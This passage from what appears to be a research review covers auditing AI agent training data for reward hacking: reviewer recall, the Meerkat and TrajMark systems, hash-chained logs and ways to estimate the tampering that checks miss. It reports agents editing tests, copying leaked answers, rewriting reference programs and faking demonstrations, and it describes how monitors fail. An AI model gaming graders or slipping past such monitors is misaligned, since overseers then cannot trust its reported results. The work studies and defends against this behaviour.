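When the models detected a hack, their descriptions usually matched the label if the agent had modified tests or targeted particular test cases, which is mildly encouraging for finding edited tests. The descriptions matched much less often if the agent had exploited leaked information, misused a tool or padded its code to look better. Results were less consistent for runtime manipulation, which includes filling a cache with the expected answers. Repeated runs of the same model agreed on only 57% of those cases.

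The researchers read 34 judgements from each model to see why it missed hacks. Reviewers often treated a hack as acceptable because the user had accepted the work. They also trusted agents that openly described their shortcuts. They dismissed other hacks as poor engineering, and a more explicit prompt did not fix this. A recorded pass could mislead a reviewer in the same way as an approving user, so a prompt that includes the reward should explain that the grader may have been wrong.

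METR's results probably overstate recall, and this benchmark probably understates it. METR's examples come from real runs, but its search favoured hacks that people could find. The benchmark's hacks are deliberately subtle, but a language model invented the conversations and tool outputs, so they may not resemble what agents do under training. Recall on a real dataset could lie anywhere between the two, and will depend heavily on how well the agents hide what they did.

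### Giving the reviewer better information

Better instructions can prevent some of these mistakes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes its methods in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025). CAISI reviews transcripts to keep cheating out of test results, but most of its advice also applies to training data.

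CAISI found it useful to start with "overzealous" reviewers that flagged too much, because people could discard false alarms but would never see what the reviewers missed. One simple rule was to flag any internet search. For reward tampering, an auditor could start by flagging every write to a file the grader reads, then work out which writes the task required.

The reviewers also needed more information about the task. They had trouble telling from a transcript whether an attempt had succeeded, so CAISI added that information. On security challenges, they often mistook legitimate solutions for cheating, and their reliability improved significantly once they could see the intended solution. An auditor can use the intended solution to find unusual successes, but it won't expose an agent that copied it, so the reviewer also has to check where the answer came from.

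CAISI gives its language-model reviewers examples of what to flag and what to ignore on each benchmark. It also asks them to identify suspicious messages by number, so that a person can go straight to the evidence, and stores people's verdicts to test later versions of the system. Clearer rules in the original task prompt also reduced false alarms. An auditor can't change the instructions an agent received in an old episode, but can avoid judging the agent by rules it wasn't given.

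CAISI combines scores from several models, which gives a finer measure of confidence than one model's score and reduces the effect of occasional errors. The models may still make the same mistakes. On the contrastive benchmark, the three best models agreed with one another 90.9% of the time, and repeated runs of a single model agreed 90.1% of the time. Some of that agreement comes from correct answers, but the similar rates suggest that a second model may add little more independent evidence than running the first one again.

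CAISI suggests discarding the affected attempts when cheating is rare, and having the scoring system automatically mark them as failures when it is common. For stored data, this would mean dropping the trajectory in the first case and relabelling it with a reward of 0 in the second. CAISI's guidance gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how much these practices improve recall.

### Patterns spread across many trajectories

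Better prompts can't help if a single trajectory doesn't contain enough evidence. When an agent reaches the right answer with no visible working, it may have solved the problem in its hidden reasoning or already had the answer. A leak becomes much more likely if every successful run on the same task produces the same unexplained answer. But a small sample is unlikely to include enough suspicious runs to compare. If there are 5 among 1,000, a random sample of 50 has only about a 2% chance of containing at least two.

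*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meerkat, a system that searches for such patterns. The user describes the forbidden behaviour in ordinary language. Meerkat converts each trajectory into a list of numbers that represents its content, then uses these lists to group similar trajectories into a hierarchy of clusters. A language-model agent looks over the clusters, opens the suspicious ones, and compares the trajectories inside. It returns groups of trajectories that together show a violation, and a score for each trajectory.

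They tested Meerkat on collections of up to 100 coding trajectories, no more than 5% of which contained hacks (except that the smallest collections had one in ten). The measure was average precision. To calculate it, one goes down the list from the most suspicious trajectory and, each time a hack appears, notes what share of the trajectories so far are hacks. The average of those shares is 1 if all the hacks are at the top. These are the results for collections of 100:

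| Benchmark | Reviewer model | Reviewing one at a time | Meerkat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | Qwen3.5 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Contrastive benchmark | Qwen3.5 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Contrastive benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Contrastive benchmark | GLM-5 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Meerkat helped on ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by cheating, but not on the contrastive benchmark. This is surprising because comparing trajectories helped a lot in the earlier study that introduced the contrastive benchmark. However, Meerkat's results are reported as average precision, which depends only on the order of the scores, while the earlier study scored yes-or-no verdicts. Comparing trajectories may mainly make cautious reviewers more willing to call something a hack, without greatly improving their ranking. Each hack in these benchmarks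 is also contained in a single trajectory, so Meerkat had few patterns spread across trajectories to find.

Meerkat had a clearer advantage over single-trajectory review on a different task, where a user splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts and sends them separately. In one set of biology cases, with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, its average precision was 0.14, compared with 0.01 for a reviewer that read each conversation alone. Clustering did not always explain the advantage, since an agent that searched without clusters did almost as well on those cases. On similar cybersecurity cases, that agent scored 0.46 with the same model, compared with 0.10 for Meerkat.

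An adversary can also attack the clustering itself. Stein and colleagues scattered related conversations across unrelated clusters by adding specially chosen text to them, which cut Meerkat's average precision from 0.10 to 0.01. The attack required full access to the embedding model, which an agent in training would not normally have.

### What Meerkat found in public benchmarks

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests how well agents work at a command line. Stein and colleagues examined 1,264 successful runs from seven of its highest-scoring submissions. The top-ranked submission gave its agent a file of extra instructions, and they concluded that this file had supplied the correct answers to two tasks.

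One of those tasks was to find the best language-embedding model on a historical leaderboard. The file contained the expected answer and a note that an earlier run had failed by giving a different one. The agent first did its own research, which did not support the expected answer. It then read the file, submitted the name given there, and checked the result against the same file.

The other task was to work out the structure of a statistical network from data. The system loaded the instructions silently, so they never appear in those runs, but all five successful runs skipped the analysis and wrote down the exact correct structure. In one, the agent described it as the known answer "from guidelines". A leak is much harder to dispute because the same thing happened in all five runs.

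The two tasks account for nine confirmed runs, but 110 of the submission's 364 successful runs mention the file or "project guidelines". Stein and colleagues estimate that if those runs had performed like the same model in another submission, the pass rate would have fallen from 81.8% to 71.7% and the submission from first place to fourteenth. This is an upper-end estimate, because many of the instructions seem to have been ordinary advice about installing software. The developer supplied the file, so the agents had not tampered with the grader, but a dataset built from passing runs would still have included the leaked answers.

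The choice of language model mattered too. Claude Opus 4.6 found both leaks and raised one false alarm. GPT-5.4 found one leak and raised three false alarms, while GPT-5.4-mini found neither and raised four. In another submission, Meerkat found that an agent had rewritten a reference program and its input data to make the expected output easier to match. This attempt at reward tampering failed because the grader restored the input files and required a program the agent had never written.

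CyBench is a set of security challenges in which an agent must recover a hidden string. Among 464 successful runs, Stein and colleagues confirmed 16 in which the agent had cheated, often by downloading a published solution. CAISI had previously reported four, so they describe this as nearly four times as many examples as previous audits had found. But the two audits covered different runs, with different models and internet access, so the comparison doesn't show that Meerkat's recall is four times higher.

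One passage in the paper gives 36 cases instead of 16. This is the sum of the 16 confirmed cases, 11 runs where the agent tried to cheat but then solved the challenge properly, and 9 legitimate runs that the system misclassified. A person had to separate the three groups. The 11 failed attempts at cheating would also matter in a demonstration dataset, even though their rewards are correct.

Meerkat also found what Stein and colleagues call the first documented reward hacking on BountyBench, which asks agents to demonstrate real software vulnerabilities. One agent could not start the vulnerable program, so it wrote a script that searched the source code for the vulnerable line and then ran an unrelated demonstration. The grader accepted the script because it succeeded on the original code and failed on the repaired version, and would have accepted it again in a clean re-run.

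### Reviewers in training pipelines

Some developers now run reviewers as part of training. In *Feyospace-v1*, Li, W and colleagues (2026) kept 164,269 trajectories for training security agents after checking each one by execution and auditing its evidence.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's technical report on a family of language models, describes several stages of review. Before a coding task is used for training, an agent attempts it four times. An auditing agent then sees all four attempts together, with their conversation logs, code changes and test results, and the reference solution. It sets out what a correct solution needs, judges each attempt, and then compares its verdict with the recorded reward. If it considers a passing attempt wrong, the developers check whether the tests are too weak.

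Another agent looks for ways to cheat in each environment. It found many that the developers had never seen in training, and each round of fixes exposed more. The developers repeated the process until the agent found no more. Agents might still discover new exploits during training, so the developers also regularly audit trajectories offline and use the findings to repair the environments.

For most coding tasks, a reviewer also checks attempts during training. It compares attempts at the same task and can inspect the code and run tests. If it confirms that an attempt relied on an external or leaked answer, the system changes that attempt's reward to 0 and recomputes the advantages for the whole group. An auditor would make the same correction to a stored group of attempts, but here it happens before the update.

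The online reviewer checks only groups that contain both passes and failures. The system leaves groups in which every attempt passed out of its online updates, so tampering that succeeded on every attempt would not affect those updates. But if a developer later reused the passing attempts as demonstrations, the demonstrations would include trajectories the reviewer had never checked. When the reviewer returns an unusable result, the system falls back on the original advantages, which leaves any false reward in place.

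Grading used 12.7% of the compute for training the larger model, whose reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million. Grading therefore cost about $330,000, which includes judging the quality of honest solutions. Reviewing an existing dataset would still incur the cost of reading the attempts, but they would not have to be generated.

### Why a detected share is not the true share

*MiMo-V2.6* reports that, with these corrections in place, the logged share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training. If the share covers all of the roughly 25,000 trajectories in a training step, that is up to about 500 hacks per step. The share excludes any hacks that the reviewer missed. Because the confirmation rule concerns external and leaked answers, the share is also a poor measure of other kinds of reward tampering.

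If c is the true share of hacks, R the reviewer's recall and F its false positive rate, the detected share is

d = cR + (1 − c)F

Requiring evidence before confirming a hack should keep the false-positive rate, F, low. Estimating the true share of hacks from the detected share requires knowing both recall and F. If the detected share is 2% and F is 0, the true share is 2.3% at 87% recall but 10% at 20% recall. If F is 2%, the reviewer would report a 2% share even if no agent had hacked anything.

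Changes in the share of trajectories that a reviewer flags can also mislead. When a system removes the reward only from hacks that its reviewer catches, training can favour the ones it misses. Suppose 3% of trajectories contain hacks early in training and the reviewer catches 60% of them. Later, 5% contain hacks but the reviewer catches only 20%. With no false alarms, the flagged share would fall from 1.8% to 1% even though hacks had become more common.

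## What can records of a trajectory's origin prove?

Records of a trajectory's origin can prove that nobody changed it after the episode, and they can show which datasets and models later used it. They can't prove that the agent earned its reward, because an accurate record may describe an agent that tampered with the grader. Other checks also depend on these records, since a reviewer can learn what the agent did from a stored transcript only if the transcript is complete and unaltered.

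### What to record

A trajectory's *provenance* is the record of how a developer's systems produced, scored and later processed it. In *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents*, Yan, Fu and colleagues (2026) propose a standard format for such records, the agent trajectory data protocol. It divides a trajectory into events, each containing what the agent observed, its internal state (such as its plan), its action, the outcome, the reward, and metadata such as the model version. The table compares the protocol with what an auditor needs.

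| What the record should hold | What an auditor uses it for | Where the protocol puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy checkpoint | Finding everything else the same model produced | Model version or checkpoint |
| Environment image | Finding every episode that ran with the same flaw | Versions of the tools and agent software |
| Grader version | Finding every reward that a faulty grader gave | No named field |
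| Tool calls and their results | Seeing what the agent did | Actions and outcomes |
| Final-state snapshot | Recomputing the reward | File and database snapshots, where policy permits |
| Who or what assigned the reward | Telling the original score from later corrections | No named field |
| Every later transformation | Finding edited, shortened or merged copies | Redaction and lineage fields, versioned datasets |

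The two missing fields matter when auditing for reward tampering, because without them someone who discovers a bug in one release of a grader can't tell which rewards that release produced. A developer could easily add both fields to the metadata.

Yan and colleagues' protocol handles late rewards well because it lets a developer add rewards to an event without changing the original record. A test failure or a human correction may arrive days after the episode. If a grader gives an episode 1 and an auditor later gives it 0, the record should hold both scores. Overwriting the 1 would hide that the original grader accepted the episode, so nobody could count the episode when measuring a check's recall.

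Yan and colleagues also want each event labelled according to whether a developer can replay it exactly, approximately or not at all. An auditor would then know in advance which episodes the trusted function can re-score. The protocol is still mostly a proposal. The accompanying prototype, AReaL 2.0, captures conversations and tool calls from a deployed agent and trains on them, but Yan and colleagues leave the full protocol and replay for later work.

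### Building a hash chain

Hashes, which the file checks used to compare grader files, can also protect a whole log if each one includes the hash before it. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the records of an episode, H the hash function, and ‖ the joining of two pieces of data. Then

h₁ = H(r₁)

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

A developer could build and check the chain as follows:

1. A logging service outside the agent's environment passes on each tool call and records the call and its result.
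2. The service hashes each new record together with the previous hash.
3. When the episode ends, the grader sends the reward directly to the service, which adds a closing record with the reward, the episode's ID and the number of records.
4. The service signs the final hash with a private key that the agent can't reach.
5. An auditor later recomputes every hash from the stored records and uses the matching public key to check the signature.

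Suppose an episode has five records, and the third shows the agent overwriting test.py. If someone replaces that record with a harmless file read, h₃ changes, and so do h₄ and h₅. The signature covers the old h₅, so the check fails. If the service kept its own copy of the intermediate hashes, the auditor can also see that the first mismatch is at the third record.

Without a signature, anyone who can write to the log could change the third record and recompute the later hashes. An agent with access to the signing key could do the same and sign the result. The service also has to observe the tool calls itself. If the agent writes its own records and the service only signs them, the agent can leave out the edit to test.py and still get a valid signature.

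Signing each episode separately doesn't expose the deletion of a whole episode. To catch that, the service can also chain the final hashes of successive episodes.

### Append-only and tamper-evident logs

An *append-only* log accepts new records but has no operation for editing old ones, so software that uses the log as intended can't change them. An administrator, or an agent with access to the underlying storage, could still alter the file without leaving a trace. A *tamper-evident* log, such as a signed hash chain, lets an auditor detect such a change but doesn't prevent it.

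People sometimes describe both append-only and tamper-evident logs as immutable. In *VST*, Li, Liu and Liu (2026) built a log of messages between AI agents that search for stock-trading signals. They call the log immutable but explain that they mean only append-only, and they don't claim that it is tamper-evident. Their records are still useful for cleaning data. Each message points to its source file and to the log of the agent that produced it. The system also keeps rejected trial runs but labels them as rolled back, which excludes them from the positive training examples.

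### Locating later edits with TrajMark

Signatures help only if they stay with the trajectory, and developers often export trajectories to public datasets and leaderboards without the metadata that held the signatures. *TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the evidence into the agent's visible actions. While a coding agent works, the software inserts extra read-only actions called seals. A secret key determines which of twelve kinds of seal belongs at each point.

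The software closes a segment of the trajectory when the agent takes a critical action, such as editing code or running tests. When several critical actions come in a row, only the first closes a segment. It then summarises the segment by counting each kind of read-only action and listing the critical actions in order, with their target filenames. It computes a keyed hash of this summary, the segment's number and the previous seal. The remainder after dividing the hash by 12 selects the new seal. A group seal covers each pair of segments, and a terminal seal covers whatever remains at the end.

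A verifier with the same key repeats the calculation. If someone has deleted a test run from the fourth segment, the recomputed hash will probably select a different seal from the one in the trajectory, and the verifier reports that segment. An altered segment still matches its seal by chance about one time in 12. If a group seal also covers the segment, both seals match about one time in 144, assuming the edit changed only that segment's contents.

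Zeng and colleagues tested three agent programs with three language models each. They tried every eligible single edit, including edits to the seals, and detected 95.5–100% of them, depending on the program and model. When they made one random edit to a trajectory's ordinary actions, the verifier reported a region containing the edit in 95.8% of cases. The median region was 15 actions long and the average trajectory about 41, so the verifier typically narrows the search to a little over a third of the trajectory. A hash chain can identify the exact record.

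Detection was weakest for the agent program OpenHands. When the researchers deleted half of the actions, detection fell to 84.8% with one language model. Many OpenHands trajectories had no terminal seal, so deleting a critical action along with its seal could leave no evidence that the segment had existed.

The detection rates may be too optimistic for an audit. Zeng and colleagues counted only new alarms, identified by comparing each edited trajectory with its unedited original. An auditor has no original, and a failed tool call or the wrong key can also raise an alarm. The seals don't cover full commands, tool outputs or rewards, so someone could change the text an agent wrote into test.py without raising an alarm if the action type and file name stayed the same.

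In one of the agent programs, the seals added about seven actions per trajectory, or 22%. Agents solved 26.9% of tasks with TrajMark and 26.3% without it, so the seals did not noticeably reduce performance. But a model trained to imitate marked trajectories might learn to produce the extra actions unless the developer removed them first. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed or hash-chained logs wherever the signatures can stay with the data. Neither method can show whether someone edited a log before the developer adopted that method.

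### Proving which data trained a model

A signed trajectory doesn't show which models trained on it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a proof that connects a model to its dataset. Before training, the developer hashes each example with information about its source and preprocessing, then hashes the results in pairs, level by level, until one hash, the root, remains. The root commits the developer to the dataset because changing any example would change the root. Showing that one example belongs to a dataset of a million takes about 20 hashes, one for each level.

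The developer records the root before training, along with hashes of the starting model and the declared training settings. Each training step then gets a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Here the statement is that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the declared settings. A hash chain connects the steps:

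hₜ₊₁ = H(hₜ ‖ H(Δₜ) ‖ ηₜ ‖ metaₜ)

where Δₜ is the change to the model's weights, ηₜ is the learning rate, and metaₜ includes a commitment to the batch. The system finally combines the proofs for all steps into one.

Akgül and colleagues report that proving a training step takes 17–31 seconds when training adjusts only a small set of added weights, and that checking the final proof takes less than 0.2 seconds. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps one after another would take about 5–9 hours, although several machines could share the work. Proofs for training all of a large model's weights would require much more computation.

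After an audit, a developer could commit to the cleaned dataset and prove that fine-tuning used nothing else. However, the proof covers only training from the declared starting model onward. It would still be valid if that model had already learned from tampered trajectories, or if the audit had missed some in the committed dataset.

### Authentic records of tampered episodes

A validly signed log of one of o4-mini's false passes in the arithmetic environment would accurately record the edit to test.py and the reward of 1, even though that reward was false. If a developer then trained on the episode, a training proof could correctly confirm that the training took place.

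A signature check detects reward tampering only when the agent changes a stored reward after the logging service has signed it. Suppose the agent made such a change in 5 of 100 tampered episodes and altered the grader's code or inputs in the other 95. The signature check would then have a recall of 5%.

The log can still help an auditor find the other 95, because the agent can't remove the evidence of its own tool calls. But a logged command may show only that the agent ran a script, not which files the script changed. The final-state snapshot can reveal any changes the agent left in place.

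### Tracing an exploit through the data

Provenance is most useful for purging after someone has found an exploit. Suppose a developer discovers that the grader in environment image E7 accepts any program that exits early with a success status. The developer repairs the grader and searches the records for every episode that used E7.

The search returns 4,000 episodes, of which the old grader accepted 1,200. Running the repaired grader on the saved final states confirms 1,140 passes and rejects 60. Reading those 60 trajectories confirms that all of them used the exploit. The developer then follows the records forward:

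| What the records identify | How they identify it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 60 false passes on E7 | Environment image, then re-scoring | Changes their rewards to 0 |
| Dataset D1, with 800 accepted E7 episodes | ID of each source trajectory | Removes the 40 false passes it contains |
| Dataset D2, with shortened copies of D1's entries | ID of each original entry | Removes the 40 copies made from false passes |
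| Model A, trained on D1 | Hash of its training dataset | Flags it for testing or retraining |
| Model B, trained further from model A on clean maths data | Parent checkpoint | Flags it as well |
| Model C, trained on D2 | Hash of its training dataset | Flags it as well |
| 9,000 later episodes by model A in other environments | Policy checkpoint | Reviews them before reusing them |

An audit of model B's own training data would find nothing wrong, since the false passes reached model B only through model A. The 9,000 later episodes are also easy to overlook because none of them used E7, but model A may have learned to exit early and done the same in those episodes.

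The developer can also trace the false passes back to the policy checkpoints that produced them. If one checkpoint produced 50 of the 60, its other episodes are worth checking, including those in environments with no known flaw.

However, a connection to E7 isn't evidence of tampering. Of the 1,200 accepted episodes, 95% were honest, so deleting all 1,200 would waste good data. If new models often train on older models' outputs, nearly all of a developer's models and data may eventually descend from one bad dataset. Lineage is therefore more useful for choosing what to check first than for deciding what to delete.

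### Violations in a checkpoint's history

*RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses lineage to audit AI agents that run experiments to improve a smaller language model. The system records each experiment's starting checkpoint, the action taken (including the data and settings), the resulting checkpoint and the evidence collected, and links the experiment to the earlier ones whose checkpoints it continued from. The store is append-only, so the agents can flag an experiment but not remove it.

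The audit counts a submission as hacked if any violation affected it or an earlier checkpoint in its lineage. If an agent corrupts shared data or a shared evaluator, every affected submission counts as hacked. Du and colleagues exclude hacked submissions from the accepted results but include them in the total when calculating the hacking rate.

Under this rule, the rate counts contaminated submissions rather than separate violations. Suppose an agent runs ten experiments, each continuing from the previous checkpoint, and commits one violation in the third. The last eight submissions all count as hacked, so the rate is 80%. The rule is sensible for excluding unreliable scores, but it would be too coarse for a set of trajectories like the one from E7, where the auditor can separate honest passes from false ones.

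In one audited run, an agent system called Kimi Agent Swarm merged four checkpoints it had trained, mixed in the official instruction-tuned version of the model at a 20% share, and submitted the result. Du and colleagues treat this as a hack because the task was to improve the base model through training. A good score from the merged model would look like the result of successful training. Their rules for confirming this kind of violation require the full chain of parent checkpoints, the training commands and the merge scripts, plus hashes of the weights where necessary.

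The published hacking rates include behavior other than reward tampering, such as training on test questions. Codex's rate was 32.9% when it worked freely and 10.5% when it had to use the structured experiment system. Claude Code's rate fell from 8.2% to 4.7%, and the full RSI-Master system's rate was zero. The structured system also restricted what the agents could do, so the lower rates don't show how much the lineage records contributed to the drop.

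A rate of 0.0% also means only that the audit confirmed no violations. A language-model agent searched the records, and human experts rechecked the hacks it reported. The audit rules do distinguish a complete search that found nothing from a partial one, which Du and colleagues don't count as evidence that no violation occurred.

### When the lineage is missing

If nobody recorded the environment version, an auditor may be able to estimate it from dates, but this fails when two versions ran at the same time. The auditor can also search the trajectories for traces of the exploit, but that search finds only recognisable cases and can't show which other episodes ran under the same flawed grader.

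Rewriting a trajectory makes it harder to trace. A hash identifies only exact copies, so it no longer matches after a pipeline shortens the trajectory or uses another model to rephrase the reasoning. Searching for similar text may find light edits but can miss a thorough rewrite. A summary of several trajectories needs the IDs of all its sources, or some of them will be untraceable. Removing duplicates can also erase part of the lineage, so if two datasets contain the same trajectory and the pipeline keeps one copy, it should keep both source IDs.

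Redaction can also remove evidence. If a developer deletes tool outputs to protect private information, the record may no longer show that the agent read a hidden answer. Yan and colleagues suggest storing protected fields separately, so that most users see a redacted version while approved training jobs can use the sealed original. Auditors would also need access to the original.

Examining a trained model rarely makes up for a missing record of a trajectory's origin. According to Akgül and colleagues, tests can't reliably confirm or rule out that a specific record was in the training data. TrajMark can identify the source of a batch of marked trajectories, but its guarantees don't cover arbitrary batches that mix sources. Averaging the weights of several models makes it even harder to identify which one was trained on tampered data.

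Suppose the developer in the E7 example had merged the 800 entries of D1 with 49,200 others and discarded the source IDs. Finding the 40 false passes could then require re-scoring all 50,000 trajectories instead of 800. If the developer had also discarded the final-state snapshots, re-scoring might not be possible.

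## How can an auditor estimate how much tampering every check missed?

An auditor can have people read a random sample of the trajectories that passed every check, compare what two detectors found, or insert known cases of tampering and count how many a detector catches. Each method depends on an assumption that the stored data can't confirm. Comparing detectors is the riskiest of the three when both are language models, because models often make the same mistakes, and tampering that both miss makes the estimate too low.

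### The missing number

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a developer has a million accepted trajectories and 1% of them are tampered. A reviewer with 85% recall and a 5% false positive rate would sort them like this:

| | Tampered | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,500 | 49,500 | 58,000 |
| Kept | 1,500 | 940,500 | 942,000 |

The 1,500 misses make up about 0.16% of what the developer keeps, but the auditor sees only the totals. If people read all 58,000 flagged trajectories, the auditor also learns that 8,500 of them had been tampered with. That isn't enough to calculate recall, which also depends on how many tampered trajectories the reviewer missed. Recall would be 85% if it missed 1,500 and 50% if it missed 8,500, and the auditor would have the same results either way. Gabor and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that nearly all unflagged submissions were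 clean.

More logging doesn't solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues showed that true and false rewards can produce identical logs, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proved that this remains so even if the log includes the model's parameters and gradients. A monitor that uses only this log will raise an alarm equally often whether every accepted response is correct or some are hacks.

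In the proof, any accepted response could be the wrong one. A reviewer that treats a deleted assertion as suspicious has information that the proof doesn't include. But the auditor still needs true labels for at least some accepted trajectories to measure how well that reviewer works.

### Sampling the unflagged trajectories

The auditor could pick 300 of the 942,000 unflagged trajectories at random and have people check them. If a share p of the unflagged trajectories is tampered, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is

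(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. If an auditor finds no tampering in 300 trajectories, the upper 95% confidence limit on the tampering rate is about 1%.

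That limit is loose. One per cent of the unflagged trajectories is 9,420, so the auditor could claim only that recall was at least 47%, when it was really 85%. A sample of 300 would contain no tampering about 62% of the time, so finding none is unsurprising. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 16 tampered trajectories and would narrow the estimate of recall to about 78–91%.

Larger samples take a lot of work. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), people spent about 500 hours labelling whether each of 2,458 outputs from AI agents met one criterion, or about 12 minutes per label. At that rate, checking 300 trajectories would take about 60 hours, and checking 10,000 would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

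*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using an upper limit, such as the 1% here, as a cautious estimate in later calculations can backfire. It recommends combining the sample with whatever else is known about the rate. Priors that are meant to be neutral can give quite different estimates. After no finds in 300, a uniform prior gives an average estimate of 0.33%, or about 3,100 missed trajectories, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 0.17%, or about 1,600.

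An auditor can also sample more heavily where tampering is likely. Suppose 42,000 of the unflagged trajectories come from hard tasks and contain 1,260 of the 1,500 misses. A sample of 300 from those tasks would turn up about nine misses. The other 900,000 trajectories still need a separate sample, and finding no tampering in 300 of them would allow for up to 9,000 misses.

All these limits cover only tampering that the people checking the sample would recognise. If they recognise 60% of it, the 1% limit becomes about 1.7%. In Peng and colleagues' study, two groups of trained annotators agreed on 90.4% of labels, even though the researchers had chosen clear criteria. If people also wrongly report 1% of honest trajectories, a sample of 300 will produce about three false finds and probably no real ones. A second person should therefore confirm each find, although this won't catch tampering the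 first person missed.

People who check runs for tampering also need more than the transcript. Zheng and colleagues gave a language model the task, the agent's trajectory and the outcome for a small sample of runs, and it missed 65% of the reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. Their own labels also drew on the environment's configuration, a record of how the outcome was produced, and the grader's source code, which shows what could affect the score. People who are given only the transcript may report little tampering because they can't see it.

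### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease appear in neither of two registers.

Suppose detector A finds 80 tampered trajectories and detector B finds 60, with 40 on both lists. A found 40 of B's 60, or two thirds. If A also catches two thirds of all the tampered trajectories, its 80 finds imply a total of 120. The general formula is

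N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each detector found and m is the overlap. Together the detectors found 100 different trajectories, so the estimate is that both missed 20. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study of two disease registers, also uses the estimated total to calculate recall. Here A's recall would be 67%, B's 50%, and their combined recall 83%. The study's version of the formula, which corrects for small samples, gives a total of 119.5 with a 95% interval of about 105–134.

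That interval accounts for chance but not for violated assumptions. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists four assumptions. Applied to an audit, they require that both detectors cover the same trajectories and use the same definition of tampering, that the auditor can tell which trajectories both detectors flagged, that neither detector influences the other, and that every tampered trajectory is equally likely to be caught.

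The auditor must also remove false alarms before counting. In the million-trajectory example, suppose a second reviewer has the same error rates as the first and makes its errors independently. Each flags 58,000 trajectories, and 9,700 are on both lists. With these raw counts, the formula gives almost 347,000 tampered trajectories. If the auditor counts only confirmed cases, each list has 8,500, with 7,225 on both, and the formula gives the correct 10,000. Running both reviewers on a random tenth of the dataset would cut the number of flagged trajectories to confirm from about 106,000 to about 10,600.

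### Shared blind spots

Suppose the smaller example actually contains 200 tampered trajectories, and in 80 of them the agent altered an installed package that neither detector examines. The detectors could still find 80 and 60 of the other 120, with an overlap of 40. The estimate would again be 120, and their combined recall would appear to be 83%, when it was actually 50%.

The estimate can also be too low when both detectors could in principle catch every case. Suppose 100 cases are easy and 100 are hard, and each detector independently catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 100 cases, 82 of which are on both lists, so the formula gives 122 instead of 200. The estimate is low because a case that one detector finds is probably easy, so the other detector probably found it too.

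Detectors that specialise in different kinds of tampering cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If the lists of 80 and 60 overlapped by only 5, because one detector looked for edited tests and the other for altered packages, the formula would give 960.

An auditor can't tell from the two lists which of these situations applies. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which compares registers of deaths at work, cites earlier warnings that neither independence nor an equal chance of capture can be tested directly. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) makes a similar point about language models, that without an answer key, the same verdicts could result from either independent or correlated errors.

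A third detector helps. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources because checking the dependence between two requires another. With several lists, a statistical model can allow for dependence between pairs, but it must still assume that there is no additional interaction involving all the lists at once, according to *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026). If all three detectors don't check installed packages, they will all miss the same 80 cases.

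When the detectors probably share blind spots, the estimate is best reported as a minimum. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) does this for a related estimate, the number of useful prompt changes its search has not yet found. It notes that this number tends to be too low and includes only changes that its sampling process could find.

### Inserting known cases

In a seeded test, the auditor plants trajectories with known tampering in the dataset and counts how many the reviewer flags. The planted trajectories should be ones that fooled the original grader, since the real cases did. Neither the reviewer nor the people checking its work should know which trajectories were planted, and the auditor must remove them before training.

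If the reviewer flags 255 of 300 seeds, its measured recall is 85%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Dividing the 8,500 confirmed real cases by 0.85 gives an estimated total of 10,000, which means the reviewer missed about 1,500. The auditor can also hide seeds in the sample that people read, to measure how much tampering those readers recognise.

Seeding the data with known tampering measures a reviewer's recall only for the kinds of tampering inserted. Suppose the reviewer catches 95% of edited tests, which make up 80% of the real tampering, and 45% of everything else. Its overall recall is 85%, so if it catches 8,500 real cases, it misses 1,500. An auditor who seeded only edited tests would divide 8,500 by 0.95 and estimate about 450 misses.

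Seeds also need to contain the same information as the real logs. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of trajectories in which agents exploited flawed tasks, used GPT-5.4 as the reviewer. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 82% of these trajectories when shown the agents' full reasoning, 62% after the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove mentions of hacking, and 44% when shown only the actions and their results. METR had found that removing reasoning had little effect, but few of its hacking runs had any visible reasoning.

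If the million trajectories contained only actions and the reviewer's recall was 44%, the reviewer would catch 4,400 tampered trajectories and miss 5,600. An auditor who measured recall using seeds with full reasoning would assume it was 82% and, from the same 4,400 catches, estimate only about 970 misses.

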